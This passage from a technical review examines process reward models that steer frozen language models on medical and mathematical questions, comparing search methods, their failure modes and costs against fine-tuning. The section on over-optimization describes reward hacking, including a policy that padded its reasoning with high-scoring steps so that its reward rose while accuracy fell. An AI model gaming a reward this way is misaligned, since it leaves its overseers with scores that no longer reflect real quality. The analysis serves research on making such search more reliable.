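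The closest follow-up since the June revision bears on this question indirectly. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, used Med-PRM's step scores to train policies on test questions without giving them the answers. The trained policy then answered by voting over 16 samples, with no judge. They compared this with leaving the policy frozen and having Med-PRM choose among 16 finished traces, either by picking the best one or by a weighted vote. Averages over four sets of medical questions were:

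| Policy | Frozen, better of the two selection methods | Trained on the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.3% | 61.4% |

For the 1.7-billion-weight model, selection with the judge's scores beat training on them by 7.7 and 5.0 points on two versions of MedQA. Fan and colleagues explain that training requires a policy able to produce better reasoning, whereas selection only needs the policy to produce a good trace occasionally and the judge to recognise it. If the small policy had much hidden ability, training should have brought it out, so the result suggests that a very small policy depends heavily on what the judge knows, though the training could also have failed for technical reasons. The paper reports all selection scores on individual sets as whole percentages, so small differences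 deserve little weight.

Fan and colleagues did not test online guidance. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the Process Reward Agents results.

### The scores beside those of other models

Sohn and colleagues describe 81.9% as the best MedQA result at the four-billion-weight scale, counting only the policy's weights. The judge brings the total to eight billion, and the retriever and reranker add more.

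Models of about that total size now do much better without a judge. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on the full MedQA test set in September. Qwen 3.5 9B, released a month before the first version of Process Reward Agents, answered 91.9% correctly in a single attempt. That is ten points above the steered Qwen3-4B and above 87%, the paper's figure for human experts. Qwen3-4B is an older model, and even its "thinking" version, trained in long reasoning, scored only 75.7% in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026).

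The record for four-billion-weight models has probably been beaten too. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned that thinking version on synthetic medical reasoning. Their model's average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks matches that of MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model with nearly seven times as many weights. MedGemma-27B scored 92.0% on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests.

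The largest models have little room left to improve on the benchmark. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, scored 96.9% in October. Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), no longer covers new models because almost all of them score over 95%.

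Small differences between these sources mean little. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.0% in Sohn and colleagues' experiments, 67.5% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's, and 62.6% on the leaderboard, which drew its own sample of questions. But Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiments and 43.3% in Vals AI's evaluation, a gap too wide to reflect medical knowledge alone.

Some models may also remember the questions, which have been public since 2020. To test for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest reconstructed about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on others. Familiarity therefore seems to raise the scores somewhat without explaining most of them. It is less of a problem for the gains in Process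 Reward Agents, because those are measured against the same policy. The judge could have seen the test questions before it was fine-tuned, but the version without fine-tuning could have seen them too, and it produced no gain without documents.

Despite these comparisons, the experiments show what Sohn and colleagues set out to show, that an online judge can improve a fixed policy. Whether the method would still help a policy that already answers 92% of MedQA questions correctly is a separate question. Only about 100 wrong answers would be left to correct, and the judge could also turn right answers into wrong ones.

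### From exam answers to patient care

The main tests all come from exams or published cases with known answers, and the policy and the judge both see the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked 12 models the same questions with and without answer options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with them to 50.9% without. Accuracy fell most for the two models with special medical training, by 40.0 and 37.6 points.

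Hiding the answer options could reduce accuracy more with steering than with ordinary answering, because a weak policy could no longer name the right option by luck for the judge to select. Sohn and colleagues could test this by withholding the options from both models and having physicians grade the diagnoses.

Freyer and colleagues also point out that MedQA questions assume the information given is enough to choose an answer. A patient's records may not be enough to make a decision, and the right next step may be another test. Exam questions give a judge little training in rewarding a policy for responding that more information is needed.

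Gains on exams may not carry over to clinical work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models fine-tuned for medicine did well on sets such as MedQA but worse than their base models on MR-Bench, which tests reasoning closer to clinical practice. Unlike fine-tuning, Process Reward Agents leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it can't damage the policy's other skills. But the judge also learned from exam questions, and it could steer a sound policy towards exam-style reasoning.

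Sohn and colleagues call their work a contribution to method, not a system ready for medical decisions. They argue that a clinical decision has to be defensible at every step, and they hope their method will produce more reliable reasoning. Their accuracy figures count only final answers, so they don't measure whether the reasoning is more reliable. Physicians could test this by grading the steps in steered and unsteered traces without knowing which is which. Each comparison should be between traces that reach the same correct answer, because the steered ones are right more often and could look better for that reason alone.

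## How search exploits errors in the reward, and what reduces the damage

Every judge makes mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' medical benchmark, for example, the best prompted model missed about a fifth of the wrong steps. Search makes these mistakes more harmful because it keeps the steps with the highest scores, and a step can score highly either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. *Over-optimization* means selecting so hard for an imperfect score that true quality levels off or declines.

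### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and usually pays too much. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces the same effect in machine learning back to 1993, when Thrun and Schwartz found that programs learning by trial and error overestimate the value of their options if they always take the highest of several noisy estimates.

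Suppose that a policy writes 16 candidates for the next step, and only one is viable, meaning that it can still lead to the right answer. The viable step's true score is 1.5 points higher than the others', but the judge adds an independent Gaussian error to every score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The viable step would outscore a given nonviable candidate 86% of the time, but it outscores all 15 only 42% of the time, because the largest of their 15 errors averages about 1.74, which is more than its true advantage. The judge is still useful, since a random choice would find the viable step only 6% of the time.

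A search makes such a choice at every step, so the risks accumulate. If each round has a 5% chance of losing every viable trace, and the search can never recover one, the chance that a viable trace survives is about 74% after six rounds, 54% after 12 (0.95¹²), and 21% after 30.

### When more candidates help and when they harm

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, turn this reasoning into theorems. They write the judge's score for a partial trace τ as

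score(τ) = V(τ) + β(τ) + ε(τ)

Here V is the true value, β is a systematic bias of limited size, and ε is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Both σ and the limit on β are assumed not to grow as the trace gets longer, because a judge can tell more about the outcome near the end.

Their first theorem concerns greedy search. If N* candidates are viable and N⁻ are not, then for any cutoff λ

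P(the search keeps a non-viable trace) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^N* · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N⁻]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian error is below x, and Γ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one, bias included. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate has an error above λ. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to beat every viable candidate whose error is at most λ. In the example with 15 rivals, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound of 33% on the failure rate, well below the exact rate of 58%.

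In the second theorem, the number of viable candidates can vary. Increasing the total number of candidates, N, makes it less likely that none of them is viable, but it also gives the judge more non-viable steps to overrate. According to Joo and Klabjan, the net effect depends on which of these effects is larger.

Random noise alone may not be enough to make extra candidates harmful. If all viable steps have one true value, all non-viable steps have another, and the judge has no bias, then a higher-scoring step is always more likely to be viable, so drawing more candidates from the same policy always helps. In this simple case, harm requires a systematic error in the judge's scores, which the bias term allows.

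Suppose that a policy writes a viable step 30% of the time, an obviously bad one 69% of the time, and a persuasive false one 1% of the time. The judge ranks the viable step above the obviously bad one, but always gives the persuasive one the top score. The search succeeds if the candidates include a viable step and no persuasive false one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N:

| Candidates | Chance of choosing a viable step |
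|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |

Up to about ten candidates, the main effect of sampling more is a higher chance of drawing a viable step. Beyond that, the candidates more often include a rare persuasive error, which the judge selects whenever it appears.

Joo and Klabjan's final result on greedy search multiplies the chances of surviving each step, as in the 54% calculation. They assume that judging gets no harder towards the end of a trace, so a longer trace raises the accumulated risk but not the risk at each step. They also treat every failure as final. By their definition, a partial trace is viable if any continuation reaches the right answer. Read literally, this makes almost every partial trace viable, because a model could always write "that was wrong" and start again. The theorem makes more sense if "viable" means having a realistic chance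 of success, but even then it is pessimistic about policies that often correct themselves.

### A test in mathematics

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested whether search helps in practice on 23 sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. They used a single policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the seven-billion-parameter judge released for it.

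| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 traces, by last score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Best of 8 traces, by summed scores | 67.6% | 82 million |
| Majority vote over 8 traces | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam of 4, by newest score | 71.8% | 202 million |
| Beam of 4, by cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 million |
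| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

Beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8 without improving accuracy. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8, and raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't improve greedy search. The policy was capable of higher accuracy, since at least one of its eight traces was right for 79.8% of problems.

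A more careful search for the highest-scoring step estimates how much another candidate is likely to improve on the best score so far, and stops when the expected improvement is too small to justify another draw. It reached at most 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8, as one would expect if the judge's highest-scoring steps are often not the best ones.

Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of one set, science questions from MMLU, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets it averaged 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8, though it wrote eleven times as many tokens. This version of the tree search uses the judge's scores only for completed traces.

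Cinquin and colleagues found that the judge's scores are most reliable near the end of a trace, where their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5. Ten steps before the end, it was about 0.37. They describe this as reliability that "degrades with reasoning depth", although the judge scores early steps less reliably than late ones. Beam search uses those early scores to decide which traces to abandon, whereas best-of-8 doesn't rely on them.

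Even exact values would predict the outcome less well at early steps, because much of the outcome still depends on what the policy goes on to write. The lower correlation there therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad at assessing early steps. The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike the two that supplied the judge's training problems, which is stronger evidence of a weakness.

Process Reward Agents use an uncorrected sum of step scores, which is biased towards long traces. The table supports the view that this bias does little harm during beam search. Summing was a poor way to rank finished traces, but in beam search the cumulative and newest scores gave almost the same accuracy.

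### Why the medical results may differ

Sohn and colleagues gained 4.3 percentage points on MedQA by using their judge during generation instead of on finished traces. Several differences could explain why search helped there but not in mathematics.

Their judge checks steps against documents, so it doesn't need to predict how the trace will end. A passage stating that posterior urethral valves reduce the amount of amniotic fluid refutes the false step as soon as the policy writes it. In mathematics, a correct step can still begin an approach that fails, and no reference text will reveal that.

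The medical judge was also trained differently, on partial traces from the policy it later steered, with labels from a teacher that had access to the right answers. It may have learned to recognise early which option a trace will end on. A close match with the policy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge also improved five policies that weren't used in its training.

The medical search drew 64 candidates in each round, and the mathematics beam drew 24. More candidates should help if the judge is accurate but could hurt if it makes systematic errors. The tasks also differ, since a medical trace that goes wrong can still end on the correct one of four options. Medical traces are probably shorter too. The mathematics solutions averaged nearly ten steps, while Yun and colleagues kept only medical traces of three to nine steps when they trained Med-PRM. With fewer steps, a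 search has fewer chances to discard its last viable candidate.

Nobody has isolated the effect of any of these factors. Researchers could, for instance, give the mathematics search 16 continuations per trace, or compare online and post hoc selection on medical questions grouped by trace length.

The accuracy of Process Reward Agents kept improving as the search budget grew throughout the range tested. But the experiments measured only final answers, so larger searches could be selecting more explanations that are persuasive but false and happen to end in the right option, without any drop in measured accuracy.

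Over-optimization has already occurred with a medical judge. Fan and colleagues trained a policy to raise the average of Med-PRM's step scores, and the average approached 1.0 while accuracy fell. Averaging lets a policy offset a weak step by adding steps that score well, so it can raise its reward without correcting the mistake. This no longer worked when they used the lowest step score instead, because extra steps can't raise the minimum.

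A search can still select padded traces that a frozen policy happens to write, even though the policy can't learn to pad its reasoning. Scoring each trace by its lowest step reward performed worst of the four rules that Sohn and colleagues compared on finished traces.

### Wider beams and more varied ones

A wider beam makes the search less likely to discard a viable trace. Joo and Klabjan extend their first theorem to a beam of w traces, which loses its last viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outrank it. In the example with 15 rivals, keeping four candidates instead of one reduces the chance of losing the viable step from 58% to 23%.

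This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If all 15 rivals are paraphrases of the same false claim, the judge will probably overrate or underrate them together. In the extreme case where they share a single error, they all outrank the viable step or all fall below it. They outrank it only 14% of the time, but a beam of four then drops it just as often as a beam of one. Even if the viable trace survives to the end, the search has to choose it over the others in the beam.

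Joo and Klabjan's own method, *maximin search*, therefore penalises sets of similar traces. From the candidates in each round, it keeps the m that maximise

(sum of their scores) − B · √(sum of Kᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j in the set)

Kᵢⱼ measures how similar traces i and j are, from near 0 for very different traces to 1 for identical ones. The sum counts each pair in both orders and each trace paired with itself. B sets the strength of the penalty.

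Suppose that a search has room for two of these candidates (the scores are invented):

- "Posterior urethral valves cause polyhydramnios", with a score of 0.90
- "Polyhydramnios is typical of posterior urethral valves", with a score of 0.88
- "A fetus with duodenal atresia cannot pass swallowed fluid", with a score of 0.80

The first two steps have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two because they have the highest scores. With B at 0.5, that pair has a value of 1.78 − 0.5 · √3.9 = 0.79. The first and third steps together have a value of 1.70 − 0.5 · √2.2 = 0.96, so maximin search keeps them, including the true third step. With B at 0.1, it would keep the two false steps.

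Joo and Klabjan prove that if the judge makes similar errors on similar traces, and the errors have a size limited by B, the penalty equals the largest possible total error for the chosen set. The rule therefore maximises the worst-case true total. Finding the best set exactly would be slow, so the program uses an approximation, which added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 traces.

They tested the method with two small policies and a judge with 1.5 billion weights. With a budget of 64 traces, the main results were:

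| Policy and problems | Best-of-64 | Ordinary beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search had the best or joint best result in 14 of the 16 comparisons, which include those with the smaller budget of 16 traces and those on two sets of competition problems. Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of the 16, which agrees with Cinquin and colleagues' finding that step-by-step search often brings no benefit.

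In Joo and Klabjan's results table, the average gain over beam search is about two percentage points, which looks large when reported as a relative improvement of 17 to 35%. The biggest relative gains come from the competition problems, where baseline accuracy is very low. In one case accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is four more correct answers in 90 attempts.

They also added artificial noise to the judge's scores on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered beam search's accuracy by 12.7% in relative terms, but maximin search's by only 1.4%. The noise was independent for each score, so the test doesn't directly check the case the penalty is designed for, in which similar traces share an error.

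Maximin search depends on a good measure of similarity. It compares the judge's internal representations of the traces, and a cruder comparison lowered accuracy from 79% to 74% on the same 100 problems. Medicine could be harder, because the statements "this condition causes too much fluid" and "this condition causes too little fluid" differ by a single word. If the judge represents them as nearly identical, the penalty could remove the true statement. The size of B is also uncertain, because without known correct scores the program estimates it from how much the step scores vary within a trace, which is a rough guide to how wrong they are.

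### Deleting steps at random

Small errors can also distort a search that samples in proportion to estimated values. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the letter example, in which a string of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s earns the reward if it contains no *c*. If the value estimates are exact except that they are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, step-by-step sampling chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

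The bias is hard to notice in one letter but accumulates over a string. The distance from the correct distribution, measured as the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of strings, is about 6% for ten letters, 19% for 100 and 55% for 1,000. Every string here still receives the full reward, so the answers remain correct, but some appear too often and others too rarely.

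In the second example, the errors reduce quality. A policy writes strings of zeros and ones, and more ones mean a higher reward, but the estimated value always arrives one step late. The estimate can't help choose the current digit, so a search that only moves forward does no better than the unguided policy. It does show whether the previous digit was a good choice. A medical judge might similarly accept a subtly false claim and detect the error only when the next step draws an absurd conclusion from it.

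Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), can use that late information because it sometimes deletes a step. At each move, it stays where it is with probability one half, a technical condition for the proof. Otherwise it chooses among these options at random, in proportion to their weights:

- adding a particular next step, with a weight equal to the policy's probability for that step times the estimated value of the longer trace
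- deleting the last step, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current trace

In the letter example, the 10% error makes the algorithm add an a too often, but it also raises the weight for deleting that a. Away from the ends of the string, when the algorithm moves, it deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if that letter is an a and 48.8% of the time if it is a b. If a program checks the final reward exactly, these effects cancel out, and with enough moves the completed strings follow the correct distribution as closely as desired.

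The algorithm progresses slowly because it deletes steps about as often as it adds them. It may also have to restart, because it can stop at an unfinished trace. The proven bound on the number of moves grows with H² · (1 + e)⁴, where H is the length of the trace and every estimate is within a factor of 1 + e of the true value. If estimates are 10% off, (1 + e)⁴ is only about 1.5. But if a judge scores a step 0.9 when its true value is 0.01, 1 + e is 90, and its fourth power is about 66 million.

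The need for an exact check on the final reward is a larger obstacle in medicine, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance when a doctor asks a new question. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require this check and needs errors to be small only on average. It guarantees that the algorithm gives most good answers a reasonable probability, but not that it chooses them in the right proportions.

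In experiments with trained value estimates, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution on the letter task than sampling without deletion, and its advantage grew with length. In another experiment, a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but the types of data and the share of distinct test cases differed little. These improvements generally took more computation. None of the experiments measured whether backtracking produces more correct answers to mathematical or medical questions.

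### Limiting how hard the search selects

Over-optimization can also be reduced by selecting less strongly. In the example with the persuasive false step, drawing ten candidates works better than drawing 64, even though the average score of the winner is lower. Khalaf and colleagues study how to find this best point for methods that choose among complete answers. They consider three ways of controlling the strength of selection:

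- Best-of-N changes the number of samples.
- Soft best-of-N chooses sample i with a probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. With λ at zero the choice is random, and with a very large λ it is the same as best-of-N.
- Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random. It adds 1 to a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then chooses the highest-scoring sample.

Best-of-Poisson needs only one setting, μ, which can vary continuously. If the scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the method closely approximates π*, the ideal distribution for the judge's scores. At the same average score, the two differ in KL divergence by at most 0.007. But if the judge's scores are wrong, a good approximation to π* reproduces their errors, so μ still has to be chosen well.

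To find one, their algorithm *HedgeTune* takes a set of answers that have both the judge's score and a true reward. It converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 and estimates the average true reward r(u) at each percentile. For best-of-N, it then solves

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side shows how the average true reward changes with N, so it is zero at a peak. In the example above, the true reward is 1 for scores between the 69th and 99th percentiles and 0 elsewhere, and the solution is N = 10.

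The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the lower half of the scores, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th and 0 above it. Best-of-N then earns an average of 0.51 with one sample, 0.08 with five, 0.94 with 500 and 0.37 with 10,000, so the average changes direction twice. The theorem holds for best-of-N if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer can't be sure of that, so measuring the true reward at several selection strengths is safer than trusting a single solution.

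In an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the judge wrong only about the highest-scoring 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. With 50 samples, the top answer comes from the misjudged 5% about 92% of the time, so errors on a small share of answers can dominate the results. The researchers also trained small judges to imitate a larger reward model, using preference data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward where over-optimization occurred, but the best choice was to ignore the judge when it consistently disagreed with the larger model.

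For a medical search, a developer could tune the number of candidates on exam questions with known answers. The best number for those questions may be too high for unfamiliar clinical cases, where the judge is less reliable. It also reflects average performance across questions. Sampling 64 candidates would help on some questions, but a single unguided answer would be better on those where the judge is wrong. The theory covers only the choice among complete answers, so it doesn't show how to set the width and branching of a step-by-step search.

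### Errors that a better search can't repair

These remedies change how a search uses the scores, but none gives the judge new information. Suppose a new guideline recommends drug B instead of drug A, but the judge's documents include only the old guideline. The judge may score steps that recommend A at about 0.9 and steps that recommend B at about 0.2, however many candidates the policy writes.

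A wider beam would probably fill with traces that recommend A. Maximin search might keep one trace that recommends B because it differs from the others, but it would still choose the trace with the highest total at the end. VGB would follow the distribution defined by the final reward, which comes from the same judge that lacks the new guideline. HedgeTune could detect the problem only if its calibration set included cases graded according to that guideline. It would then weaken the selection, and at best the policy would return to the answers it gives without a judge. To correct the scores, someone has to notice that the guideline is missing and add it to the judge's documents.

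## When to guide a frozen model and when to fine-tune it

One reason to guide a frozen model instead of training it is that a developer can add a missing guideline to a judge's documents without changing the policy. However, guidance needs a new search for every question. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a way to amortise the search, which the developer runs during training so that the improved policy needs less of it for each answer. Guidance therefore suits a service that answers few questions, changes its policy often or can't alter the weights. Fine-tuning suits heavy traffic and quick answers and, unlike guidance, can add knowledge the policy lacks.

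### What a guided answer costs

Sohn and colleagues give no prices or response times for Process Reward Agents, but the size of their search allows an estimate. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a standard rule that a model with N weights performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. Assume that a trace has six steps of 50 tokens, that a document has 150 tokens, and that the question and earlier steps take up 400. Assume also that every candidate has its own search, and that the reranker has 0.1 billion weights and reads 400 tokens for each query-document pair. One question then requires:

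| Part of the work | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes 384 steps | 19,200 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| The reranker reads 307,200 query-document pairs | 123 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| The judge reads 384 prompts of 10,000 tokens | 3.8 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The total is about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the policy's writing accounts for 0.3% of them. A vote over 64 traces, which Sohn and colleagues treat as an equal budget, would need about 1/360 of the computation. The same number of operations could also produce 14 answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model that uses 200 billion weights per token. The difference in monetary cost would be smaller, because processors read many tokens in parallel but write them one at a time.

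Both large items in the table come from the documents, so a selective search that covered only half of the candidates would cut the total by almost half. Post hoc judging takes even less compute. Med-PRM uses one set of documents per question and scores all the steps of a trace in a single pass. With 64 traces, its judge would process about 230,000 tokens and do about an eighth of the online judge's work, even though it has twice as many weights.

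A guided answer also takes longer. On a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the search above would take about 140 seconds, while a fine-tuned model writing 100 tokens per second would finish a 300-token answer in three seconds. More processors would shorten each round, but the rounds must run in order because each one extends the candidates kept from the previous round. The beam search itself isn't the main cause of the delay, since it took only slightly longer than ordinary sampling in the timing comparison in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026).

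### The break-even number of questions

Let G be the cost of training the judge and g the cost of one guided answer. Let F be the cost of fine-tuning the policy and f the cost of one answer from the fine-tuned policy. After Q questions, guidance has cost G + gQ and fine-tuning F + fQ. The two are equal when

Q = (F − G) / (g − f)

In an illustrative case, fine-tuning costs $2,000 and training a judge costs $200. A guided answer costs $0.150, roughly the price of 140 seconds on a processor rented for $4 an hour, and a fine-tuned answer costs $0.001. Fine-tuning then costs $1,800 more to set up but saves $0.149 per question, so it becomes cheaper after about 12,000 questions. A hospital with 130 questions a day would reach that number in three months. If selective search halved the cost of a guided answer, fine-tuning would become cheaper only after about 24,000 questions.

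Training a judge may take more compute than fine-tuning a policy, which would weaken the case for guidance. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning small medical policies with step rewards took about 32 hours on four H100 processors, or 128 processor-hours. The judge in Process Reward Agents learned from nearly half a million steps, if the traces had six steps each. With 10,000 tokens per step, three passes come to 14.7 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the judge would need about 240 hours on the processor assumed above, not counting the teacher's work. If F is smaller than G, the break-even number is negative, and fine-tuning takes less compute from the first question.

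If five policies share one judge, fine-tuning them at 2,000 dollars each would cost 9,800 dollars more than training the judge. The break-even point would be about 66,000 questions in total.

A developer can also shift much of the computation for search into training a second model. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* describes a small guide model that writes a short concept for each problem, which the program adds to a frozen answering model's prompt. During training, evaluating eight concepts for one problem requires 1,024 sampled answers and as many judgements, and this work takes about 94% of the training time. Once trained, the guide adds almost no computation to repeated sampling. Because the concept changes the frozen model's prompt, the method does more than select among sampled answers.

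### Keeping the system up to date

Sohn and colleagues argue that repeatedly fine-tuning each new model to keep up with medical knowledge would be too expensive. In their design, adapting to a new field means retraining one reward module. For a new guideline, changing the judge's documents may be enough, with retraining needed only if the scores don't change correctly. The published experiments use a fixed corpus, so they don't show how often updating the documents would be enough.

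This advantage is largest over policies that store medical facts in their weights. The FaithMed policy, by contrast, searches for documents while it answers, so it can read a new guideline without further training. It can also take the name of a new drug from the guideline, whereas selection can't supply that name.

The case for guidance is stronger when the policy will be replaced. The Process Reward Agents judge improved five policies that it hadn't seen in training, while a developer using FaithMed would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new policy. With the illustrative prices above, a team that fine-tunes a new policy every three months but keeps the same judge would need more than 13,000 questions per quarter to justify the extra expense. With either method, a hospital would have to retest the whole system after changing the policy, because a judge that suits one policy can fail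 with the next.

### Access to the model

Fine-tuning requires the weights or a training service run by their owner. Step-by-step guidance requires the model to continue a partial trace that the program sends back, which some commercial interfaces don't allow. The program can try pasting the trace into a new request, but this changes the prompt and may make the model start again or comment on the text. Some interfaces also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the judge can't score the original steps. Ranking finished answers requires only an interface that can return several complete answers.

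Token-level guidance needs the probabilities of possible next tokens. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few are enough. The task was for GPT-3.5 to search for homes by calling a software tool in the right sequence. OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable tokens at each position, and a separate value model adjusted their probabilities. The value model had one billion weights and was trained on 8,000 queries and GPT-3.5's responses. With one worked example in the prompt, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. Without an example, it rose only from 17.4% to 27.9%, so the method helped more when the prompt had already made good calls likely.

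### What training can add

Fine-tuning can raise the probability of steps that the policy almost never writes. The clearest example in FaithMed is MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a search tool solved 29.6% of them. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, it solved 57.8%. Selecting among the small model's own solutions might also have raised the score, but could not have supplied DeepSeek-R1's methods.

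The same training lowered the model's accuracy on other benchmarks, from 63.4% to 56.1% on MedMCQA and from 81.5% to 78.2% on HeadQA, another exam set. The average over seven benchmarks rose by only 1.7 points, and it would have fallen without the gain on the calculation problems. Freezing the policy avoids such losses. Han and colleagues found that their guided model kept more of its ability to answer medical questions than one fine-tuned on human preferences.

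Step-by-step guidance is harder to apply to policies already trained for long reasoning. Sohn and colleagues used instruction-tuned policies that write a few numbered steps, whereas a long-reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in which it tries an idea, finds a contradiction and turns back. A judge trained to give false steps low scores could remove a trace just before the policy corrects itself. Guidance also takes more compute as the number of steps grows. At 50 tokens per step, a 10,000-token trace has 200 steps, and guiding it would take at least 33 times as much compute as in the table above. Ranking finished traces or judging only the main conclusions would be more practical.

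### Frozen and trained policies compared

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour guidance. Han and colleagues compared their method, Value Augmented Sampling, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then a standard way to fine-tune language models with rewards. PPO trains a value model and the policy together, so the value model's target shifts as the policy changes. Value Augmented Sampling keeps the target fixed by training its value model on samples from one frozen policy.

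GPT-4 preferred the guided model's summaries to those of the PPO model in 60.1% of comparisons, averaged over three measures of quality. The guided model was about even with the best of 128 samples, with a preference rate of 49.1%, and used at most a sixth of the computation. PPO remained unstable on a set of chat conversations after the researchers tried three software packages and more than 20 settings.

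The first comparison gives the guided model more computation per answer. If the value model is as large as the policy and scores 20 possible tokens at each position, a guided token takes 21 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Han and colleagues also combined the PPO model with a tree search that used as much computation as their own method. GPT-4 still preferred the guided model, by 57.0% to 43.0%. This is better evidence for guidance, but it concerns the quality of summaries, not reasoning, and the matched computation excludes training.

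Later experiments make training look better. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the same judge for both purposes in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The starting policy was a three-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuned beforehand. Its judge learned to predict eventual success from 10,000 recorded attempts. In later rounds, Choudhury trained a new judge on the improved policy's attempts. Success rates on 134 unfamiliar tasks were:

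| Policy | Acting alone | Best of 16 actions at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After one round of training | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After two rounds | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the first judge's guidance, the starting policy solved four more tasks. Trained on that judge's rewards, it solved 12 more without guidance and 26 more with it. The trained policy probably gave the judge better candidates to choose from. Fan and colleagues similarly found that training on Med-PRM's scores beat selection for three of four medical policies, all but the smallest. Neither study equalises total computation, including training, so they show which method gained more accuracy but not which was more efficient.

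FaithMed also trains on step rewards, but its judge follows a checklist. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to turn the principles of evidence-based medicine into 26 yes-or-no criteria. They used 300 sample traces to merge overlapping criteria, rewrite those that rarely applied and remove those that nearly every trace passed or failed. The final 15 criteria cover five tasks: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. For example, the judge assesses a search step partly on how precise its query is, and a later step on whether its claims match the retrieved passages.

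For each question, the policy writes eight traces. The training signal for step k of trace i is

Aᵢₖ = Aᵢ(outcome) + 0.05 · Aᵢₖ(process)

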